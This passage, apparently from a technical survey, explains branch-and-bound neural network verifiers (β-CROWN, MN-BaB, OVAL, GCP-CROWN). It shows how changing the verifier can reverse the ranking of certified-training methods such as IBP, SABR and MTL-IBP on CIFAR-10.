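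Like α-CROWN, β-CROWN can match the linear program, which here includes the split conditions, and can beat it by also tightening the ranges of the inner neurons. Wang and colleagues found that repeating this tightening for every case took too long, so they compute the ranges once, before the first split, and afterwards update only the range of the neuron being split. This makes the bounds looser but lets the search cover more cases in the same time, and it worked better for most of their networks.

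The multipliers matter for completeness as well. Some combinations of splits contradict each other, so that no image satisfies them all. If $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$, then $x_1 \ge 0$, and a third neuron with input $x_1 + 0.5$ cannot be inactive. A verifier that ignores the conditions may still compute a negative bound for this empty case, with no neuron left to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch and bound can fail to be complete for this reason, even after it has considered every case, and their own verifier fell back on a linear programming solver to detect the contradictions. With multipliers, the bound itself reveals them. Subtracting $\beta z_1$ and $\beta z_2$ and adding $2\beta(x_1 + 0.5)$ changes the bound by

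$$-\beta(x_1 + x_2) - \beta(x_1 - x_2) + 2\beta(x_1 + 0.5) \;=\; \beta.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the bound rises without limit, and the verifier drops the case as soon as it turns positive.

The practical gain is speed. An earlier verifier, named BaBSR after its branching rule, computed its bounds by solving linear programs. On Base, it took an average of 2,368 seconds per problem to process about 1,000 branches, while β-CROWN with FSB took 118 seconds to process 208,000. BaBSR therefore processed about one branch every two seconds and β-CROWN about 1,760 per second, although the two results come from different machines and only β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor. The share of problems that timed out after one hour fell from 36% to 3%.

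The program built on this method is α,β-CROWN, named after the slopes (α) and the multipliers (β). It won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2021, 2022 and 2024. According to Li and colleagues, the current version can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

### MN-BaB and OVAL: fewer splits through tighter bounds

Splitting is one way to remove the error of the upper lines. Another is to describe several neurons together, so that the bound rules out combinations that no input can produce. In the example,

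$$|z_1| + |z_2| = |x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2| = 2\max(|x_1|, |x_2|) \le 2.$$

A ReLU's output is never larger than the absolute value of its input, so the two outputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, sum to at most 2. The separate upper lines allow a sum as large as 3. With the joint constraint $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, the margin is at least $b - 2$, so the verifier verifies the input with $b = 2.5$ without splitting.

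MN-BaB, which Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, uses such constraints inside branch and bound. It enforces them with multipliers as well. For the constraint above, it would add $\gamma(h_1 + h_2 - 2)$ with $\gamma \ge 0$, a term that is never positive for a real input:

$$m \;\ge\; b - h_1 - h_2 + \gamma\,(h_1 + h_2 - 2).$$

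At $\gamma = 1$ the outputs cancel and leave $b - 2$. The bound is also most sensitive to the constraints with the largest multipliers. MN-BaB's branching rule adds up this sensitivity for each neuron and splits the neuron with the highest total. A further adjustment divides the total by the expected amount of computation needed for the new bounds, since a split in one layer can require much more computation than a split in another.

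Ferrari and colleagues switched these parts on and off when verifying ResNet6-A, a CIFAR-10 network, at $\epsilon = 1/255$ on the first 100 test images. The network's natural accuracy on these images is 84%, and its accuracy under attack is 75%.

| Splitting | Joint constraints | Certified | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 30% | 0.4 s |
| None | Yes | 39% | 13.2 s |
| BaBSR rule | No | 42% | 247.1 s |
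| BaBSR rule | Yes | 47% | 212.8 s |
| MN-BaB's own rule, adjusted for cost | Yes | 55% | 170.7 s |

Splitting alone added 12 points, while joint constraints alone added 9 in about a twentieth of the time. The full verifier certified 55%, leaving 20 of the 100 images neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. A five-point difference is only five images, but joint constraints also reduced the number of cases needed for the same bound by two to three orders of magnitude. There was less to gain on ResNet6-B, a more heavily regularised network with the same architecture. A single linear bound already certified 58% of images on that network, and the full verifier certified 67%, against an upper limit of 71%.

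OVAL is the third system in common use. Its early version, as Wang and colleagues describe it, divides the linear program for each case into one small problem per layer. Each of these has a simple closed-form solution, and multipliers push the output of one layer to agree with the input of the next. This method reaches the linear program's bound, but typically only after hundreds of steps. A later version adds tighter constraints. Unlike MN-BaB's constraints, which link several ReLU outputs to each other, these link a single ReLU output to the separate inputs of its neuron. There can be exponentially many of them, so the solver works with a small active set.

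Constraints of this kind also prove the bound of 2 in the example. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, the first output satisfies $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and the second satisfies $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$. Adding these gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$. MN-BaB and OVAL therefore reach the same bound by different methods. They also nearly always agreed on the trained networks where Mao and colleagues ran both.

### Cutting planes in α,β-CROWN

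A joint constraint over a few neurons in one layer is a limited form of a cutting plane, a standard tool for optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables. Verification becomes such a problem if each unstable neuron gets a variable $p$ that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Relaxing $p$ to any value between 0 and 1 gives back the linear program. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes some of the fractional solutions but none in which every $p$ is 0 or 1. It raises the lower bound without affecting soundness.

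Bound propagation could not originally handle constraints that contain the variables $p$ or connect distant layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed this limit in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives every cut its own multiplier. A commercial solver generates the cuts on the CPU with its branching switched off, while branch and bound runs on the GPU and adds new cuts as they arrive. Because the cuts get stronger over time, GCP-CROWN starts with the easiest open cases, whereas most verifiers start with the hardest. On Base, the average number of branches fell from 208,000 to about 2,600, the average time fell from 118 seconds to 4, and no problem timed out.

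On larger networks, the solver may not return any cuts before the timeout, in which case GCP-CROWN works just like β-CROWN. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) therefore take cuts from the search itself. Each proved case rules out counterexamples with one combination of active and inactive neurons, which is useful elsewhere in the tree.

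In the example, the verifier proved the case $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$. A counterexample therefore cannot have $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, which gives the cut $p_1 - p_2 \le 0$. The method then checks whether the proof needed both conditions. Here $z_2 \le 0$ is enough, because the margin is then $2.5 - \text{ReLU}(z_1)$, which is at least 0.5. The cut becomes $p_2 \ge 1$, so any counterexample must have the second neuron active. In a larger network this constraint would apply to every open case, including those where the verifier has not yet split that neuron.

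α,β-CROWN now includes both kinds of cut. A paper that names only "α,β-CROWN" as its verifier may therefore mean a program with no cuts, with cuts from a solver or with cuts from the search, and these can certify different numbers of images in the same time.

### Cheap verifiers first

Branch and bound takes too much computation to use where a simpler method would do, so evaluations often run verifiers from least to most computation and pass on only the inputs that remain unsettled. In the four-input example, interval bounds certify $b = 4.5$, linear bounds certify $b = 3.5$, and an attack refutes $b = 1.5$, so only $b = 2.5$ needs a split.

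Mao and colleagues end their sequence with MN-BaB, a complete verifier, and limit it to 1,000 seconds per input. If MN-BaB used its full limit on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one machine would need almost 116 days. Certifying their MTL-IBP network at $2/255$ took about three days.

MN-BaB applies the same idea within its search. For each case, it first computes an ordinary linear bound, then the refined bound with joint constraints. Running a faster verifier first cannot remove a certificate, provided the slower one keeps its full time limit for the remaining inputs. It can add certificates, because interval bounds occasionally certify an input on which the stronger verifier would have timed out.

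## How much does the figure change when only the verifier changes?

On six CIFAR-10 networks that share an architecture and differ only in how they were trained, replacing interval bounds with a branch-and-bound verifier raises certified accuracy by 1.77 to 63.79 percentage points. The network with the highest certified accuracy under interval bounds has the lowest under branch and bound.

### Six networks under three verifiers

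The measurement comes from Mao and colleagues, who trained one CNN7 with each of six methods for $\epsilon = 2/255$. They certified each network on the 10,000 test images with interval bounds, CROWN-IBP bounds and MN-BaB. The network, images and perturbation set are the same across each row of the table. The last column is the MN-BaB figure minus the interval figure, in percentage points.

| Training method | Natural | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Adversarial | Gap |
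|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 1.77 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 7.19 |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 33.05 |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 51.49 |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 63.49 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 63.79 |

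The MN-BaB column counts the proofs of the full sequence of three verifiers, so it can't be lower than the other two.

For the IBP network, the choice of verifier hardly matters. Interval bounds, which take the least computation, certify 5,422 images, or 97% of the 5,599 that the full sequence certifies. For the MTL-IBP network, they certify only 62 of 6,441, or about 1%. CROWN-IBP bounds close 32.67 of the 51.49 percentage points between interval bounds and the full sequence for SABR, but only 22.69 of the 63.79 for MTL-IBP.

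Changing the verifier moves the certified accuracy of four of the six networks by at least 33 points. This is large compared with the differences between training methods, which the benchmark is meant to measure. Under MN-BaB, the best and worst training methods are 8.42 points apart.

When a verifier that uses little compute fails to prove robustness for an image, the conclusion we can draw also depends on the network. The counts below break down the correctly classified images for two of the networks.

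| Test images | IBP network | MTL-IBP network |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 6,749 | 7,882 |
| Proved with CROWN-IBP bounds | 5,457 | 2,331 |
| Left unproved by CROWN-IBP bounds | 1,292 | 5,551 |
| – proved by the full sequence | 142 | 4,110 |
| – successfully attacked | 1,139 | 1,113 |
| – still undecided | 11 | 328 |

Of the images that CROWN-IBP bounds leave unproved, 88% are attackable on the IBP network, while 74% are robust on the MTL-IBP network. The number of attackable images is almost the same for both networks, so nearly all of the difference between their CROWN-IBP figures comes from robust images that CROWN-IBP could not prove robust.

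Interval bounds miss at least 63.79 points of the MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy, and 67.07 points if all 328 undecided images are robust. Undecided images are common on networks of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark built from six other MTL-IBP networks, on which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each test image. It timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks (5%), with a timeout rate of up to 14.33%.

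### The order of the methods reverses

With MN-BaB, the six networks rank in this order, from highest to lowest certified accuracy: MTL-IBP, STAPS, SABR, TAPS, CROWN-IBP, IBP. Interval bounds give exactly the opposite order. CROWN-IBP bounds give the same order as interval bounds, except that the CROWN-IBP network is first, 0.29 points ahead of the IBP network.

Each certified figure is only a lower limit on a network's true robust accuracy, which lies between its MN-BaB figure and its adversarial accuracy. For 12 of the 15 possible pairs of networks, these ranges do not overlap, so the more robust network is known. For example, the MTL-IBP network is robust on at least 64.41% of the images and the IBP network on at most 56.10%, so the MTL-IBP network is more robust on this test set. Interval bounds put all 12 of these pairs in the wrong order, and CROWN-IBP bounds put 11 of them in the wrong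 order.

The three unsettled pairs are those among MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR, where the reversal is partly due to chance. When Mao and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, the average MN-BaB figures were 64.00% for MTL-IBP, 63.96% for STAPS and 63.62% for SABR, with standard deviations between 0.22 and 0.37 points. Another set of seeds could easily reorder them. At the bottom of the interval column, STAPS leads MTL-IBP by ten images. The rest of the reversal is much less likely to change with the seeds. TAPS averaged 61.37%, CROWN-IBP 56.69% and IBP 55.32%, with standard deviations of at most 0.68 points.

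The IBP network's certified accuracy under MN-BaB is 8.42 points lower than the other network's, and its natural accuracy is 11.33 points lower. Someone who had only interval bounds would still pick the IBP network, because they would see certified accuracies of 54.22% for it and 0.62% for the other.

### The same effect within one training method

The six networks come from six different training methods, but the reversal also occurs among networks trained with one method. Müller and colleagues trained a series of networks with SABR alone and varied the width of the small box on which it computes its interval bounds. The width ran from 1.25% of the full perturbation set to 100%, where SABR becomes ordinary IBP training. They certified every network on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with interval bounds, DeepPoly (a linear-bounds verifier) and MN-BaB.

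At full width the three verifiers nearly agree. As the box shrinks, natural and adversarial accuracy rise, and the certified figures separate:

- Under interval bounds, certified accuracy falls quickly, even though the training loss still uses interval bounds.
- Under DeepPoly it falls more slowly, but it does not rise either.
- Under MN-BaB it rises at first, then falls once the training no longer constrains the network enough for verification.

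Over part of the range, the same change to the training raises the certified accuracy measured with MN-BaB and lowers the certified accuracy measured with interval bounds. This happened at both $2/255$ and $8/255$, and the effect was stronger on a narrower version of the network. Müller and colleagues certified their main results with MN-BaB and chose a box of 10% of the full width at $2/255$ and 70% at $8/255$, whereas wider boxes would have given better results with interval bounds.

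### The gap at larger perturbations

The 63.79-point gap was measured on one dataset at one perturbation radius. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) provides a second set of measurements, covering four datasets and six settings. The paper introduced MTL-IBP and also tests two similar methods, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP. CC-IBP averages the margins from the attack and from the interval bounds before computing the loss, while Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the attack loss and the interval-bound loss.

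The paper's middle verifier, labeled "CROWN/IBP", is different from the "CROWN-IBP" in the first table, which matters when comparing the numbers. De Palma and colleagues ran full CROWN and took the better of its bounds and the interval bounds. They also used a different strongest verifier, the OVAL branch-and-bound framework with β-CROWN bounds and up to 1,800 seconds per image.

These are the results for MTL-IBP, with the weight $\alpha$ on the interval bounds in each network's training loss. ImageNet64 is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

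| Setting | Weight $\alpha$ | Interval bounds | Better of full CROWN and interval bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.08 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

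On CIFAR-10, the gap between interval bounds and branch and bound falls from 63.24 points at $2/255$ to 0.80 at $8/255$. At the larger radius on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, full CROWN gives the same figure as interval bounds, so it proved no image that interval bounds had missed. The gaps for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP at $8/255$ are similarly small, at 1.25 and 1.16 points, and full CROWN again proved no additional images.

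The radius may not be the only cause, because De Palma and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. On CIFAR-10, they weighted the interval bounds 125 times as heavily at $8/255$ as at $2/255$. A network trained with so much emphasis on interval bounds should be easier to verify with them at any radius. The table therefore shows only that, with the settings researchers choose for $8/255$, a verifier that needs little compute gives a certified accuracy about one point lower.

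A published IBP network fits the same pattern. Müller and colleagues downloaded one for $8/255$ and ran MN-BaB on it, and the certified accuracy rose from the reported 34.97% to 35.30%. For a published CROWN-IBP network at $2/255$, it rose from 53.97% to 58.19%. The verifier may not account for all of that 4.22-point increase, because the downloaded network's natural accuracy did not match the original paper's, so its weights may have been different.

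#### Two kinds of linear bounds, 28 points apart

For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, linear bounds certify 23.31% in the first set of measurements and 51.35% in the second. The branch-and-bound figures are close to each other, at 64.41% and 63.24%.

These measurements differ in both the network and the type of linear bound, and neither paper ran both types on the same network. The bounds probably account for most of the gap. The network of De Palma and colleagues was trained with a smaller weight on interval bounds (0.004 against 0.01), and interval bounds certify none of its images, so if anything it should be harder to verify with little compute. Its 51.35% also doesn't look like an accident of one training run, because Kaulen and colleagues retrained MTL-IBP with the published settings in their own software and measured 50.09% with CROWN.

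Full CROWN also changes the ranking less, at least among these closely related methods. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, branch and bound gives 63.78% for CC-IBP, 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 61.65% for Exp-IBP. The better of full CROWN and interval bounds gives 52.37%, 51.35% and 47.87%, which are much lower but in the same order. Interval bounds alone give 0.00% for all three networks, so they cannot rank them. On Tiny ImageNet the order changes, but the three networks are within 0.30 points of each other under branch and bound, so any verifier might change their order.

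### Does a cheap verifier rank networks from one method correctly?

Kaulen and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of network $k$, and there are $n$ networks without ties, the coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the six networks of Mao and colleagues, the correlation with the MN-BaB order is −1 for the order given by interval bounds and −0.94 for the order given by CROWN-IBP bounds.

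Kaulen and colleagues tuned four training methods on three benchmarks, then verified the selected networks with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They got the figure that takes less compute by running incomplete verifiers in sequence, starting with interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP bounds, then full CROWN on the images still not certified. Each coefficient is calculated across networks trained with a single method, and the number of networks is in brackets.

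| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

All twelve coefficients are positive, and their average is 0.76. So a verifier that needs little compute can be a fair guide for comparing networks from one method and still reverse the order of different methods. However, the two results were obtained with different linear bounds, and the stronger bounds here may account for part of the better agreement.

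The coefficients are highest at $8/255$, where the gap between the verifiers is also smallest. For IBP, the verifier that needs less compute ranked all 13 networks correctly. At $2/255$, the agreement is weakest for MTL-IBP, the method with the largest gap in the first table. Its coefficient of 0.33 is hard to distinguish from no relation, because ten networks in random order would give a value at least that far from zero about one time in three.

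All the samples are small. The coefficient of 1 for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet comes from two networks, so it could only have been 1 or −1. Without it, the average drops to 0.74. A coefficient of 0.70 from five networks is not much more reliable.

How the networks were selected matters more. Kaulen and colleagues guided their search by certified accuracy under CROWN, because complete verification of every candidate would have taken too much computation. They then ran α,β-CROWN only on networks from the Pareto front, meaning those that no other candidate beat on natural accuracy without losing certified accuracy, or the reverse. A network with a low CROWN figure could therefore be dropped before complete verification, even if α,β-CROWN would have given it a high certified accuracy. At $2/255$ the search also required a certified accuracy of at least 40%. The MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues,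 the best of their six under MN-BaB, has 23.31% under CROWN-IBP bounds, so it would have met that requirement only if full CROWN added about 17 points.

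## Why do some training methods need a strong verifier?

IBP training minimises a loss computed from interval bounds, and those bounds are nearly exact on the networks it produces. SABR and MTL-IBP put much less weight on interval bounds. At small perturbations, their networks are more accurate and more robust, but interval bounds on them are loose, and a verifier often has to split cases to prove that an input is robust.

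### Three losses on one input

The two-ReLU network from the earlier sections has margin $m = b - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each move by up to 1 from zero. For the input with $b = 2.5$, the true minimum margin is 0.5, so the network is robust. Interval bounds can't prove this because they give a lower bound of −1.5, while the branch-and-bound verifier needed two splits to prove it.

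Suppose this input is a training example. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, which falls as the margin $m$ grows. The true worst-case loss is 0.47. IBP training uses the interval bound of −1.5 as the margin and gets a loss of 1.70, most of which comes from the looseness of the bound.

SABR computes its loss in four steps:

1. Pick a ratio $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The small box will have radius $\lambda\epsilon$.
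2. Run an attack and keep the allowed image with the highest loss.
3. If a box of that radius around the image would stick out of the perturbation set, move its centre inwards until it fits. Call the centre $x'$.
4. Compute interval lower bounds $\underline{m}_i$ on the margins over the small box only, and use them in the loss:

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big).$$

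In the example, take $\lambda = 0.1$ and an attack that finds $x = (1, 1)$. The centre moves to $(0.9, 0.9)$, and both features range from 0.8 to 1. The first ReLU outputs at most 2 and the second at most 0.2, which gives a margin of at least 0.3 and a loss of 0.55.

MTL-IBP averages the attack loss and the IBP loss over the full perturbation set, with weight $\alpha$ on the IBP loss. With the same attack, the losses compare as follows:

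| Loss for $b = 2.5$ | Value |
|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.47 |
| MTL-IBP, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.49 |
| SABR, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.55 |
| MTL-IBP, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.09 |
| IBP (also SABR or MTL-IBP with the parameter at 1) | 1.70 |

SABR and MTL-IBP each have a parameter that makes them IBP training when it is 1 and purely adversarial training when it is 0. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if one parameter moves it continuously between these two extremes, and they proved in 2023 that both methods have this property.

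With a small parameter, the loss stays close to the true worst-case loss and constrains the weights only slightly. The network can therefore keep its two interacting ReLUs, and proving the input robust still takes two splits.

### A low loss is not a proof

Unlike the IBP loss, the SABR and MTL-IBP losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. If the attack in the example failed and SABR's box stayed centred on the original input, each ReLU would output at most 0.2. The margin bound would then be 2.1 and the loss would be 0.12, a quarter of the true worst-case loss. With the same failed attack and $\alpha = 0.01$, the MTL-IBP loss would be 0.10.

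Müller and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on MNIST so that an exact solver could compute the true worst-case margin, then compared that margin with several approximations on 100 test images. SABR's bounds often missed the true worst case, but on average they were closer to it than either interval bounds over the full set or the estimates from a stronger attack than the one SABR uses in training.

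The position of the box matters a lot. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ with $\lambda = 0.05$, they changed only how they chose its position and certified 1,000 test images.

| Position of the small box | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Around the result of a multi-step attack (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Around the result of a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Around the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
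| Random | 84.1% | 28.3% |

The training loss for all four networks used interval bounds over boxes of the same size, but certified accuracy fell by more than half when the boxes were not near the worst case.

The published training recipes depart further from the worst-case loss. At a perturbation radius of $2/255$, De Palma and colleagues let MTL-IBP's attack search a radius of $4.2/255$, so even the attack part of the loss can exceed the true worst case. Also at $2/255$, Müller and colleagues multiplied the outputs of unstable ReLUs by 0.8 while computing SABR's bounds, which makes the boxes smaller than those interval arithmetic would give.

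### What exact interval bounds cost

Interval bounds lose precision when a feature affects a later neuron along paths with opposite signs, as $x_2$ does in the sum $z_1 + z_2$. For two linear layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and input radii $r$, the exact output radius is $|W_2 W_1|\,r$, while interval bounds give $|W_2||W_1|\,r$. The two are equal for every $r$ only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign.

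Robustness does not require this, but IBP training rewards it. The example network could become exact under interval bounds by changing its margin to

$$m = b - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1).$$

The true minimum is still $b - 2$, and interval bounds now give exactly that value, so they certify all three robust inputs instead of one. However, the network no longer uses $x_2$, so natural accuracy falls if that feature helped to tell the classes apart.

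Müller and colleagues found signs in the gradients that a step of IBP training does less for natural accuracy than a step of SABR training. They compared the direction in which each training loss moves the weights with the direction that would lower the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with $\lambda = 0.05$.

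Recomputing the loss over the full perturbation set with DeepPoly instead of interval bounds lowered it considerably for the SABR network but not at all for the IBP network, whose interval bounds were already nearly tight.

Mao and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds often gives worse results. When Müller and colleagues used CROWN-IBP bounds inside SABR's small box, certified accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.7%. Earlier work attributes this kind of result to loss surfaces that are less smooth, have jumps and change sharply with small changes in the weights. A verifier avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients to adjust the weights. Methods such as SABR therefore train with loose bounds and certify with tight ones.

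### How boxes grow from layer to layer

For each wrong class, the interval lower bound on the margin is the centre of an interval minus its radius. The centre is roughly the margin at the middle of the box. The radius acts as a penalty, and Müller and colleagues analysed how quickly it shrinks when SABR uses a smaller box.

They define a layer's growth rate as its mean output radius divided by its input radius. The rates multiply, so the growth over $L$ layers is

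$$\kappa = \kappa^1 \kappa^2 \cdots \kappa^L.$$

If all inputs to a linear layer have the same radius, each output radius is that radius times the sum of the absolute weights in one row. The growth rate of a linear layer is thus a constant, whatever the size of the box. In three CIFAR-10 networks trained for $2/255$, the average row sum was:

| Training | First layer | Fifth layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
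| Attacks only | 4.56 | 22.47 | 40.07 |
| SABR | 0.73 | 5.62 | 34.32 |
| IBP | 0.64 | 31.77 | 97.20 |

Training with interval bounds lowers growth in the first layers, but the IBP network has the largest growth of the three at the end. A wide interval can still be tight if the neuron's output really varies that much.

The growth rate of a ReLU layer does depend on the size of the box. If a ReLU's input has centre $c$ and radius $\delta$, its output radius is

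- 0 if $c \le -\delta$, because the neuron is always inactive,
- $\delta$ if $c \ge \delta$, because it is always active,
- $(c + \delta)/2$ in between, where it is unstable.

The layer's growth rate is the share of active neurons when the box is tiny, and it approaches one half as the box becomes very large and nearly every neuron becomes unstable. If the centres are spread symmetrically around zero, the rate is one half at every box size.

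The theorem concerns centres that lean negative. Let $p$ be the density of the centres and $R(\delta)$ the mean output radius. If $p(-z) > p(z)$ for every $z > 0$, then $R$ grows faster than linearly: for all $\delta' > \delta$,

$$R(\delta') > R(\delta) + (\delta' - \delta)\,R'(\delta).$$

The proof takes two derivatives:

$$R'(\delta) = \tfrac12 P(-\delta < c < \delta) + P(c > \delta), \qquad R''(\delta) = \tfrac12\big(p(-\delta) - p(\delta)\big).$$

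The condition makes the second derivative positive. As the box widens, neurons with centres near $-\delta$ stop being always inactive, and their contribution to the slope rises from 0 to one half. Neurons with centres near $\delta$ stop being always active, and their contribution falls from 1 to one half. The slope increases if there are more neurons near $-\delta$ than near $\delta$.

A piecewise-uniform density gives an explicit formula. Let the density be $a$ between $-l$ and 0 and $b$ between 0 and $l$, with $l = 1/(a+b)$ so that the total probability is 1. (This $b$ has nothing to do with the feature in the example.) For $\delta \le l$,

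$$R(\delta) = \frac{a-b}{4}\,\delta^2 + \frac{b}{a+b}\,\delta.$$

With $a = b$ the quadratic term vanishes and $R(\delta) = \delta/2$, the symmetric case. If three quarters of the centres lie below zero, with $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.25$ and $l = 1$, a box of radius 1 has a mean output radius of 0.375, and a box of radius 0.1 has one of 0.02625. The smaller box is therefore 10 times narrower than the larger one before the ReLU and about 14 times narrower after it. This effect compounds with depth. CNN7 has six ReLU layers, and if the linear layers between them restored the wide box to radius 1 each time, the small box would end up about 99 times narrower than the wide one.

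This is how a tenfold smaller box can weaken the penalty by far more than a factor of ten. The theorem's condition is an idealisation, though. Müller and colleagues found that 74% of the ReLUs in an IBP network and 64% in a SABR network are inactive on unperturbed images, so the centres do tend to be negative, but the theorem requires this tendency at every distance from zero. Their measurements still support the general picture, since the loss in the IBP and SABR networks grew roughly exponentially with box size. In a network trained only on attacks, it grew just slightly faster than linearly, which they attribute to the large number of unstable ReLUs.

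### How many neurons are left to split

Looser bounds also leave branch and bound with more unstable neurons to split. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at $2/255$, Mao and colleagues got a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons by running 50 randomly perturbed versions of each image through the network and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. They got an upper bound by counting the neurons that interval bounds could not prove stable.

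| Training method | Sampled lower estimate | Interval upper limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% | 0.29 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% | 0.53 |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% | 0.68 |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% | 1.32 |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% | 1.45 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% | 1.89 |

The two numbers are nearly equal for the IBP network, so interval bounds correctly classify almost every neuron as stable or unstable. For MTL-IBP, more than half of the neurons that interval bounds flag as unstable may be stable. Ranking the networks by the difference between the two numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the certified accuracy they gained when MN-BaB replaced interval bounds, except that SABR and STAPS swap places.

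All these shares are small, even for MTL-IBP, which makes branch and bound feasible. Müller and colleagues had earlier made a similar count with interval bounds and included a network trained only on attacks. The share of unstable ReLUs was 1.18% for IBP, 3.67% for SABR and 65.5% for the attack-trained network.

The 65.5% is an upper limit computed with interval bounds, and the true share could be much lower. Mao and colleagues used sampling on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and found that an IBP network had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, which uses attacks alone. That difference is far smaller than the one between 1.18% and 65.5%, although it comes from a different dataset. But loose ranges make verification harder even when few neurons really switch, because a verifier can treat a neuron as stable only after proving that it is.

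The share of active neurons is a less reliable guide. On unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, 35.9% of the ReLUs were active in the SABR network, compared with 26.2% in the IBP network, and Müller and colleagues took this as a sign that SABR regularises less. But on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, Mao and colleagues found fewer active neurons with TAPS and MTL-IBP than with IBP, although both methods had higher natural and certified accuracy.

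### The right setting depends on the verifier

This explains the SABR experiment from the previous section, where shrinking the box at first raised certified accuracy under MN-BaB but lowered it under interval bounds. A smaller box weakens the penalty, which lets the network become more accurate and more robust, but it also makes the bounds looser. Certified accuracy rises as long as the verifier can make up for this looseness, which MN-BaB can do over part of the range and interval bounds cannot do at all. Müller and colleagues suggest that the added accuracy may rely on complex interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures.

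De Palma and colleagues concluded in 2023 that, in general, the less precise the verifier, the larger the best value of the training parameter $\alpha$. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, an $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 gave the best trade-off between natural accuracy and certified accuracy under branch and bound, while certified accuracy under interval bounds kept rising as $\alpha$ grew.

De Palma's 2026 paper shows the same pattern with a different parameter. The method adds a term that pulls a network's inner activations towards those of a "teacher" network trained against attacks. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, certified accuracy first rises and then falls as the weight on this term increases. It peaks at a lower weight under the better of CROWN and interval bounds than under branch and bound. Someone who tuned the weight with an incomplete verifier would therefore have picked a different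 network.

The SABR paper also attributed the method's success to its loss being a better approximation of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this idea on SABR, MTL-IBP and the similar CC-IBP. They could not compute the true worst case, so they used the bounds obtained by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin, for 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images. The closest approximation did not necessarily give the best combination of accuracy and robustness. Training losses above the branch-and-bound value did better at $2/255$, while losses below it did better at $8/255$. A hundred images is a small sample, but the result favours the simpler explanation that these methods work because their parameter can be matched to the perturbation radius and the verifier.

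### Why the gap narrows at larger perturbations

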